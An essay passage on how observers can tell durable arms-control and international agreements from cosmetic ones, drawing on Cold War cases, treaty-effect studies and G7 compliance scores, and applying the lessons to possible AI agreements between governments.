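Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and soon began proposing arms cuts. American officials discounted his early proposals. This was reasonable because, in Yarhi-Milo's judgment, nothing Gorbachev offered in 1985 or 1986 was costly enough to be convincing. In December 1985 Reagan said Gorbachev was still dedicated to traditional Soviet goals.

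Gorbachev's costly actions came later. In 1987 he accepted American terms for the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which required larger cuts from the Soviet side. That September his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told the US secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev confirmed this publicly in February 1988. Later that year he proposed competitive elections with secret ballots and an independent judiciary. In December 1988 he announced large unilateral cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe.

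Reagan and Shultz began to change their minds in 1987. According to Yarhi-Milo, the first withdrawals from Afghanistan and the proposals for political reform persuaded them in 1988. Shultz said that leaving Afghanistan would break the Soviet principle of "never letting go". After the Moscow summit that May, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era.

Signals that demanded less of the Soviet Union also mattered to Reagan. He met Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some received exit permits, he counted this among the "real deeds" coming from Moscow.

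Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defence until November 1987, never changed his mind about Soviet intentions. He wrote in 1990 that neither the INF treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". In 2002 he still described Gorbachev as a committed communist. Weinberger's private papers were classified, so Yarhi-Milo relied on memoirs and interviews, which may make his views look more consistent than they were.

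The intelligence agencies were also slower than the president. In their joint estimates from 1985 to 1987, they treated Gorbachev's offers as tactics to hold back American weapons programmes, especially missile defence, while he rebuilt the economy that supported Soviet military power. They did not revise this view until the middle of 1989. The change was limited, and five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they still described the intentions of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, as hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

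The sceptics had serious reasons. The Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear forces, in June 1979 and invaded Afghanistan six months later. It intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980. In the late 1980s the American defence establishment believed that Soviet military power was still growing and that the Warsaw Pact was ahead of NATO in almost every category of forces. The intelligence agencies also judged that the INF treaty left Moscow just as able to wage a nuclear war. The cuts announced in December 1988 were only a promise until troops began to leave, and American estimates of the military balance changed in late 1989, after the withdrawals had begun. By then the announcement had reached level 3 on the follow-through scale, within 12 months of being made.

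The agencies were probably right about much of Gorbachev's motive too, since he did need to spend less on the military. But they drew the wrong conclusion from that motive. A government that cannot afford an arms race has good reason to keep an agreement that slows one, at least until its economy recovers.

The analysts' evidence was also weaker than it looked. They overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, and in 1986 some of the CIA's Soviet specialists worried that the projections were too high. Yarhi-Milo also found that the analysts reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future forces and then inferring intentions from those projections. A policy change in Moscow could hardly affect such an estimate until equipment began to move.

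It is difficult to say how much harm the delay did. It did not prevent the INF treaty, because the agencies' views had little influence on Reagan and Shultz. Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, and later said he had little confidence in the intelligence reports on the Soviet Union. So one harm was that the people negotiating with Moscow had no expert analysis they trusted.

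Delay probably did more harm after George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989 and spent several months reviewing policy towards Moscow. The two countries did not sign START, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons, until July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. If Bush had moved faster, there might have been time to agree on more with Gorbachev, who was willing. But START involved hard disputes of its own, and nobody knows what else Gorbachev could have accepted in early 1989. The delay seems to have taken months away from negotiation, though there is no clear evidence that it prevented an agreement.

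### Which habits lead to trusting too early or too late

Personal meetings helped Reagan recognise a real thaw before the experts did, but they badly misled Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, in September 1938. After meeting Hitler, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Some of his ministers were sceptical because Hitler had broken earlier promises. Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Meetings probably lead people to trust too early more often than too late, because sincere and insincere leaders both try to make a good impression.

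Observers who judge a rival by counting its weapons are slow to trust it when it becomes friendlier, because forces shrink well after policy changes. They can also be too calm about a rival that is weak but arming. In 1934 the British military chiefs thought Germany was unlikely to risk a war with Britain while the military balance was against Germany, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. An agency that judged a rival by its AI chips and data centres could make both mistakes. It would also learn little from an agreement on testing or accident warnings, because such an agreement could work well without changing the number of chips.

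Because of their prior beliefs, hawks tend to recognise threats early and thaws late, and doves do the opposite. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, wrote less than a week before the 1939 invasion that Hitler was as likely as any other foreign statesman to keep his word. Vansittart was right about Germany, but Weinberger, an equally firm hawk, missed the change in the Soviet Union. A good record on one rival is therefore limited evidence of good judgement about the next.

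It may help to decide in advance which actions would be convincing. From 1987 Reagan named several that he wanted from Gorbachev, including withdrawal from Afghanistan, freer emigration and the release of certain dissidents. When Gorbachev did some of these things, they were harder to dismiss. Weinberger seems to have wanted Gorbachev to give up communism, a condition that no arms agreement could have met.

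A test can also come too late to be useful. In July 1937 Henderson wrote that he was reluctant to believe Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it went back on the two countries' 1935 naval agreement. Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939, six weeks after German troops entered Prague.

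## Statistical studies of whether treaties and summit pledges change behaviour

Officials who study one rival closely, as Henderson and Weinberger did, can forget to ask how often similar promises change behaviour. An estimate should start from that frequency, called the base rate, before considering the signs. The earlier Bayesian example started from an invented 20 per cent chance of commitment.

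Nobody has measured how often AI agreements change behaviour, because the agreements are too few and too recent. Researchers have evaluated older treaties, and since 1996 a group in Toronto has graded how well the G7, a club of seven rich democracies and the European Union, keeps its promises. Most treaties outside trade and finance show no measurable effect, yet the G7 has scored 80 per cent or more for every summit since 2021. These results seem to conflict mainly because the G7 scores measure whether governments did what they promised, while researchers studying treaties try to measure whether the treaty changed what governments did.

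### What 224 evaluations of treaties found

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review that Steven Hoffman led at the Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group. Hoffman explained in Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The team then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, these covered 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

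Poirier and Hoffman told policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. Some estimated effects were harmful, and the most harmful were those of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which included a rise in child labour. By contrast, child labour fell in countries that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a trade treaty.

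Outside trade and finance, the team also compared four features of treaty design. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only feature associated with better results. The team had planned this comparison before seeing the data, in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But enforcement provisions can't fully explain why trade treaties do well, because only nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties in the review had them, according to CTV News. A country can punish a trading partner by raising its own tariffs, whether or not the treaty provides for it.

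Treaties that came out of larger negotiating forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

### How far to trust the review

A treaty may have had an effect even if studies have not detected one. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough to show that they worked, and the average effect for a field cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

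The studies measured very different outcomes, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A large effect can therefore have a low Z-statistic if the estimate is imprecise. An effect of 20 with a standard error of 10 has a Z-statistic of 2, half that of an effect of 2 with a standard error of 0.5. This problem is probably worst for security. Economists can study trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year, but wars and secret weapons programmes are rare, so even a large effect on them may be too uncertain to stand out.

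The review also left out bilateral treaties, including the American-Soviet arms agreements, which are the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

Treaties seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing influence governments, through social pressure and shared norms, more than the later legal steps do. But the same pattern would also appear if governments signed treaties when they were already about to change course. Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before its ratification.

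Treaties may also have more effect together than singly. Eslava, Esteves and Rohner (2025), in *Peace Rules! The impact of a rule-based international order on peace*, used data from 1850 to 2014 and found that surges in multilateral treaty-making protected small countries from wars with greater powers. To separate cause from coincidence, they relied on worldwide shifts in the number of treaties, which no single pair of countries controls. Their finding on security is more encouraging than the review's, but the benefit went to pairs of countries unequal in power, which the United States and China are not.

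### How the G7 scores are made

The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group divides each summit's documents into commitments. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, quotes the group's definition of a commitment as a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent". Analysts select about 20 priority commitments and search public sources for what each member did about them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise.

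The group then converts the averages into percentages, with −1 as 0 per cent, 0 as 50 per cent and +1 as 100 per cent. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The average was +0.61, or 80 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the 2024 summit and 96 per cent for 2023.

Converting the scores to percentages makes weak results look better than they are. The lowest score, 31 per cent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. No member complied fully with that promise; five got a 0 and three got a −1. But a reader could take 31 per cent to mean that the members did about a third of the work, or that a third of them did all of it.

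G7 members have scored high on compliance with their AI commitments. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92 per cent for the four AI commitments from the 2018 to 2023 summits that the G7 Research Group had scored, against 78 per cent for commitments on all subjects since the G7 began. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) adds a score for one more AI commitment, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen add scores for two.

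| Summit | What the members promised on AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | To promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% |
| 2019 | To keep exploring ways to share research and best practices | 100% |
| 2021 | To aim to rally partners around an open, human-centric approach | 94% |
| 2023 | One of the summit's six AI commitments | 100% |
| 2024 | To work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
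| 2025 | To sustain investment in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI | 88% |
| 2025 | To adopt AI to help build secure, resilient and affordable energy systems | 88% |

Average compliance with the seven AI commitments scored is about 91 per cent. Kirton concludes that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise together. The evidence for this is thin, since G7 leaders made roughly 105 commitments on AI between 2018 and 2025 and the group chose which seven to score. Scott, in *G7 France*, gives a much lower average of 74 per cent for a wider set of 22 commitments on digital subjects.

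The wording is a bigger problem. A government could hardly fail to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". One that already subsidised AI for small firms could keep the 2025 promise to "sustain" such investment by leaving its budget unchanged. That would not reach level 3 on the follow-through scale, because level 3 requires a change in conduct.

None of the seven promises required a government to stop an AI project, admit an inspector or delay a release. Dobson, in *G7 France*, sees something similar in the group's scores on development aid, where high compliance came from "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control". The minerals roadmap was more definite because it had to include minimum criteria for the market. Failure is easier to see when a promise is definite, but one low score can't show that definite promises usually fare worse.

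### Full compliance and little change

Governments can earn high compliance scores by making easy promises, much as the orchestras in Downs and colleagues' example may have avoided mistakes by playing Haydn. Suppose a government tests 40 per cent of its companies' new AI models before release and already plans to test 60 per cent by next year. The table compares two agreements it might sign.

| | Shallow agreement | Deep agreement |
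|---|---|---|
| Share of models it must test | 60% | 90% |
| Share it would test anyway | 60% | 60% |
| Share it actually tests | 60% | 80% |
| Likely G7-style score | +1 | 0 |
| Change due to the agreement | None | 20 percentage points |

A government can comply fully with a shallow agreement and break a deep one, even though only the deep one changes its behaviour. Anyone comparing compliance scores would therefore recommend more shallow agreements.

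Downs and colleagues found real agreements that resemble the shallow one. SALT II, for example, allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as they had planned. Governments have made deeper agreements on trade. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed on much larger cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper cuts without stronger protection against cheating.

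The managerial school, led by Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, blames most broken promises on causes other than bad faith and draws the opposite lesson from high compliance. Downs writes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the school regards formal enforcement provisions as "almost irrelevant".

Chayes and Chayes oppose sanctions partly for practical reasons. Sanctions are expensive, work mainly against weak countries, and can set off a cycle of retaliation that does more damage than the original breach. They would rather settle disputes by discussion, help countries that lack money or skills, and make everyone's conduct more visible. They argue that visibility deters cheating even without the threat of punishment, because a government that expects to be found out expects to gain less.

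Some evidence favours them. Downs and colleagues concede that the INF treaty, START and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe demanded large cuts without enforcement provisions, but argue that the cuts look large only compared with the plans of a Soviet system that soon disappeared. That may be true, but it makes their argument hard to test, because they can attribute any deep agreement that lasts to a change in what the parties wanted.

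Downs and colleagues have the better argument about what compliance rates prove. If governments avoid promises that would need enforcement, a high compliance rate cannot show that enforcement is unnecessary. Hoffman's review also fits their view better, since enforcement provisions were associated with better results and transparency rules were not. But governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties deserve less of the credit. Poirier and Hoffman go too far when they write that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement.

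### Who chooses to sign

Governments choose which agreements to join and how demanding to make them. This selection problem can make a treaty look effective even if it does not change behaviour.

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in a certain weapon and 20 would like to have it. All 80 uninterested countries join a treaty banning it, as do five of the interested ones. The treaty has no effect, and 40 per cent of the interested countries try to build the weapon. That makes two of the 85 members, or about 2 per cent, and six of the 15 non-members, or 40 per cent. A simple comparison of these two rates would suggest that the treaty had cut the risk by about 95 per cent.

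This problem is serious for studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because many of its members never wanted nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six found that proliferation was lower among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

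Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, based on its circumstances. They then matched country-years that looked alike except that one country had joined and the other had not. In the imaginary example, comparing the five interested members with the 15 interested non-members would remove the false effect.

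For the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the difference between members and non-members persisted. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, almost six times as high.

The method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has strong reason to hide that. Nuclear programmes are also few and secret, so a new document about one country can change the results. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far, but warns that such methods may never isolate the treaty's effect.

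If the estimate is roughly right, an average can hide a large effect from a single treaty, since Hoffman's review found no measurable effect for security treaties as a group. The NPT is also unusual. International inspectors monitor its members' nuclear activities, and some powerful countries have been willing to punish violators with sanctions or force. CSIS points out that this can restrain even a new government that regrets its predecessor's decision to join, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Most AI agreements so far have no comparable inspections or enforcement.

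### Using these figures to judge an AI agreement

The treaty studies justify starting with a fairly low estimate of the chance that a new AI agreement will change behaviour, especially if it has many members and no penalties. That chance can't be calculated from the studies' averages, because the average effect could be the same whether one treaty worked very well and nine did nothing or all ten worked slightly. Another limitation is that the studies cover binding treaties, while most AI agreements are non-binding.

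A high G7 score is even less useful as a starting point, because the G7's members are mostly allies, whereas the United States and China are rivals. A high score may also indicate a shallow promise. Suppose governments earn high scores on 95 per cent of their shallow promises and 60 per cent of their deep ones. The likelihood ratio is then 60/95, or about 0.63, so a high score should make an observer slightly less confident that the promise was deep. A low score on a vague promise would be more informative, because the government would have failed to do even the easy part.

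Governments would gain little by cheating on an incident channel, so it could work without penalties. They would be much more tempted to break a limit on the size of training runs, and neither the G7 scores nor typical shallow treaties can show whether they would keep it.

An observer can avoid part of the selection problem by recording, on the day an agreement is announced, what each government has already legislated, budgeted or publicly planned. Only conduct that goes beyond this record should count in the agreement's favour, such as letting the other side's experts watch safety tests when no earlier plan included it.

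## Arms-control agreements that lasted and ones that did not

The American-Soviet arms agreements missing from Hoffman's review are too few for statistical analysis, but officials and historians have described several in detail. The main cases below pair an agreement that changed what governments did with one that mostly didn't, to examine whether anyone could have told the two apart when they were signed.

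### A ban without inspectors and a ban with them

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up these weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final wording with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

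According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971 and notes that the documents are still secret. On either account, the Soviet Union almost certainly never meant to comply with the convention.

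The new programme used genetic engineering, then a recent technique, to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities under three ministries and Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only. Some plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. In October 1989 the director of one of the main research centres defected to Britain, and five months later the British and American governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, and that September Russia agreed to let outsiders into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

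The BWC scores 0 at both 12 and 24 months, because it was not yet in force and had produced no body or procedure. The destruction of the American stocks does not count toward the score because the United States had announced it in 1969, before the treaty existed, though a scorer in 1974 might have given the treaty a 3 for it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) records that by May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors visited all 31 American and 133 Soviet declared facilities within a 90-day period to check the declared figures. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540.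 The United States could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviet side could do the same at a plant in Utah.

Inspectors sometimes needed instruments to identify a missile, because the banned SS-20 looked identical from the outside to the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

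Both governments began staffing the INF Treaty's inspections early. According to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, Reagan ordered the creation of an inspection agency on 15 January 1988, less than six weeks after the signing and before the Senate had approved the treaty. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the Soviet Defence Ministry hired a group of young language graduates to deal with the American inspectors.

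The INF treaty scores 3 at 12 months because American inspectors had been entering Soviet missile bases since July 1988. It scores 4 at 24 months because inspections continued after George H. W. Bush became president. That change of president was an easy test, since Bush had been Reagan's vice-president. The treaty faced a harder test in December 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over Soviet duties under the treaty.

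### One leader, two kinds of conduct

The two bans make a good comparison because Gorbachev was responsible for both at the same time. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the biological programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg, citing Politburo documents, is certain that he knew about it. During the same months, Gorbachev's government was destroying the last of its INF missiles in front of American inspectors.

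Someone who judged both agreements only by whether Gorbachev was sincere would therefore have been wrong about one of them. Western officials had been slow to believe him about missiles, and any who then believed him about biological weapons would have been too trusting.

Inspectors are probably only part of the explanation. Soviet military officials lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and by 1990 he was losing control of the country. Still, he had overruled the Defence Ministry on missiles, where he could not have hidden it if he had given in.

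The lack of inspections was a poor guide to which side would cheat, though, because the United States had also agreed to drop them and had already given up its weapons. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that honest governments may have reasons to keep inspectors out. Without inspections, cheating is less risky, and a government that complies can't prove it. American intelligence made the second problem worse by using a double agent, until 1971, to tell Moscow falsely that the United States was still running a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that this didn't affect the Soviet decision, but there were no inspections that could have exposed the lie.

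### What the Stockholm inspections gave away

The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 gave attentive observers a hint about the INF treaty more than a year before the treaty was signed. In it, 35 states agreed on rules to make military exercises in Europe less alarming. The State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) sets them out. A state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers if there were more than 17,000 troops. Exercises with more than 75,000 troops needed two years' notice. Any of the 35 states that doubted another's compliance could ask for an inspection, which the other could not refuse.

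For the first 18 months of the talks, the Soviet Union and its allies wanted a general declaration, while NATO wanted specific measures. Moscow did not indicate that it would accept inspections until late summer 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before given foreigners an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory.

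Accepting inspections required fairly little of the Soviet Union. Inspectors came in teams of four to look at exercises, and a country could make only one such inspection a year outside its own alliance. There were five inspections in 1987, one of them by the United States. Yarhi-Milo's view that Gorbachev gave up too little in 1986 to convince a sceptic is therefore still defensible. But the Soviet Union had abandoned a long-held objection to foreign inspectors, and the INF treaty required that concession. One speaker in the Helsinki Commission's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence and Security Building Measures*, the record of a hearing in Washington, called it a "historic move" and promised to watch "if and how it is implemented". That assessment seems about right. Stockholm scores 3 at 24 months, although the agreement was only politically binding.

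The Stockholm agreement grew out of a weaker one, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was also non-binding. Under the Act, states were asked to give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, but only a 250-kilometre strip of Soviet territory was covered. The Act had no inspections, but it provided for follow-up conferences, and one of those led to the Stockholm agreement, which covered all Soviet territory west of the Urals.

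Members of the BWC have had much less success in adding the verification that the treaty left out. In 2022 they set up a working group to discuss how to strengthen it. In February 2026 they still disagreed over whether all verification measures had to be legally binding, and CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) recorded complaints that the consensus rule gives each member a veto. By August the group had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of its draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but the part on verification mostly lists what future discussions might cover. The group's last five working days begin on 7 December 2026, and the Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini has warned that the whole process could implode if they fail. Governments that sign an AI agreement now and leave verification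 for later may manage to add it, as happened at Stockholm, but they may also still be negotiating it decades later, as the BWC's members are.

### Why the INF treaty still died

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as its text provided, although its ban had no end date. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile, and it repeated the accusation every year from 2015 to 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

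Continuing the inspections might not have prevented cheating. It would certainly have made some kinds riskier, but inspectors mostly went to declared sites, and a government could have built a forbidden missile elsewhere. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, in the Los Angeles Times, was already arguing in 1988 that the treaty contained so many inspections for political reasons, because the public had come to believe that earlier treaties could not be verified.

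The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles and lasted for more than 30 years, so it was not a false thaw. Its eventual end does not change that, because hardly any agreement survives every later government.

### A pledge about targets and a code for ships

The second pair of agreements were smaller promises. On 14 January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May they would stop aiming their strategic nuclear missiles at any target. The two countries would then no longer run their nuclear forces "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries", according to the text in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994). In June 1998 Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, made a similar pledge about American and Chinese missiles.

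The 1994 detargeting pledge required little technical change. According to the FAS summary of the agreement, three of the four American missile types held no target information. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference point, so the Americans aimed it at the ocean. Either side could restore the old targets in seconds or minutes. Waller (1997), in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*, told Congress that in January 1995 the commander of Russia's missile forces showed an American television crew his war room and said that he could retarget and launch most of his missiles from there "in a matter of minutes". Two days later Clinton cited the pledge in his State of the Union address.

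The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted that outside observers had not been allowed to confirm the new targeting settings, but said the detargeting pledge might make an accidental launch less dangerous. Critics quoted by the Arms Control Association said the pledge had no practical military significance.

Both governments probably kept their 1994 pledge. It still scores 0 at 12 and 24 months because it led to no body, procedure or change that outsiders could check. The 1998 pledge scores 0 for the same reason. Both pledges were false thaws that governments could keep in full without changing much.

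In the 1960s, before the Incidents at Sea agreement, American and Soviet ships followed each other closely and sometimes collided, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two navies signed the agreement on 25 May 1972 at the Moscow summit, where larger agreements on nuclear weapons overshadowed it, according to a historian at the Naval War College writing for the U.S. Naval Institute.

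The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching them. Crews could not simulate attacks or shine searchlights at the other side's bridges. The Soviet negotiators also wanted fixed minimum distances. The Americans refused, and the two sides agreed to return to the question but have never settled it. A year later they extended the agreement to non-military ships. They also met every year to review complaints.

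In 1980, American officials considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy had accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new agreement, and pointed out that the review existed to handle such complaints. The Americans went to Moscow but turned down the usual lavish outings. Soviet officers kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

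In 1983 John Lehman, the US secretary of the navy, told reporters that when the Americans had raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman served in the Reagan administration and had little reason to flatter Moscow, so his account is decent evidence that conduct changed, although it comes from only one side.

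The agreement scores 2 at both 12 and 24 months, for its reviews and the 1973 extension, and 4 by 1983. A scorer who stopped at 24 months would have missed most of its value. The scale has this weakness when the promised conduct is routine and the agreement is tested late.

Eleven more NATO members signed agreements with the Soviet Union similar to the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. INCSEA has not stopped dangerous flying. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. Reviews have also sometimes been several years apart. But the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records that the two navies were still consulting in May 2021, 49 years to the day after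 the signing.

### Which signs were visible at the start

These cases suggest five signs that an observer could look for on the day of signing. The table also includes the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which lasted even though neither side could verify what the other told it.

| Agreement | Specific duties | A way to check | Standing body or regular review | Professional users who need it | Large cost already paid | Level at 24 months |
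|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly | No | No | No | By the US only | 0 |
| INF treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few at first | No | 4 |
| Stockholm, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Follow-up meetings | Armies | No | 3 |
| Detargeting, 1994 | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes, each navy sees for itself | Yes | Navies | No | 2, later 4 |
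| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Only that the line works | No | Leaders, in a crisis | No | 2, later 4 |

Having a way to check compliance is the sign that best separates the durable agreements from the cosmetic ones. Three of the four durable agreements had such a check, or all four if the hotline's test messages count, and neither of the two cosmetic agreements did. The raw counts give an infinite likelihood ratio, which six cases cannot support. A common correction adds two imaginary agreements to each group, one with the sign and one without. The shares become four of six and one of four, for a ratio of about 2.7, or 3.3 if the hotline counts. Even these ratios are probably too high, because people remember these agreements for turning out well or badly, and the two groups would differ less clearly in a random sample.

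Specific duties were a surprisingly weak sign that an agreement would last. The detargeting pledge named the weapons, the action and the deadline, and it was still cosmetic. The BWC was also specific, banning development, production, stockpiling and transfer. In these cases, specific duties were about as common in durable agreements as in cosmetic ones, a ratio close to 1. Precision matters mainly because inspectors need to know what to count, so a precise promise that nobody can check is little better evidence of durability than a vague one.

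Large concessions made in advance also did not help show which agreements would last. The only example is the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was not evidence of Soviet plans. The INF treaty required concessions soon after it took effect. Inspectors arrived 30 days later, and the Soviet Union had to let them into its bases or openly break its word. An observer who can't find a concession already made can look for one due within months.

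Standing bodies are useful while both sides still want the agreement. The Special Verification Commission, which the INF treaty set up, met 26 times and amended the inspection procedures 16 times. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also had a commission, precise limits and regular inspections, but Russia let these arrangements lapse. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They were due to resume in August 2022, but Russia refused because of American support for Ukraine, UPI (2022) reported. That November, Russia called off a commission meeting in Cairo the day before it was due to start, according to *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022).

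In 1980 American officials had considered the same move and decided against it. The two bodies were too similar in design for that to explain the difference. The US Navy wanted cooperation from the Soviet navy every day at sea, while by 2022 Moscow seems to have valued the New START inspections less than the chance to punish Washington.

Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits unless the United States resumed nuclear testing, according to IntelliNews' *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*. The treaty expired in February 2026. On the same day, the two governments announced they would restart high-level military talks, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. Inspections stopped first, then meetings, then formal participation. The limits lasted longest, at least on paper. An interruption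 in inspections may therefore give some warning of trouble, even if its initial cause is innocent.

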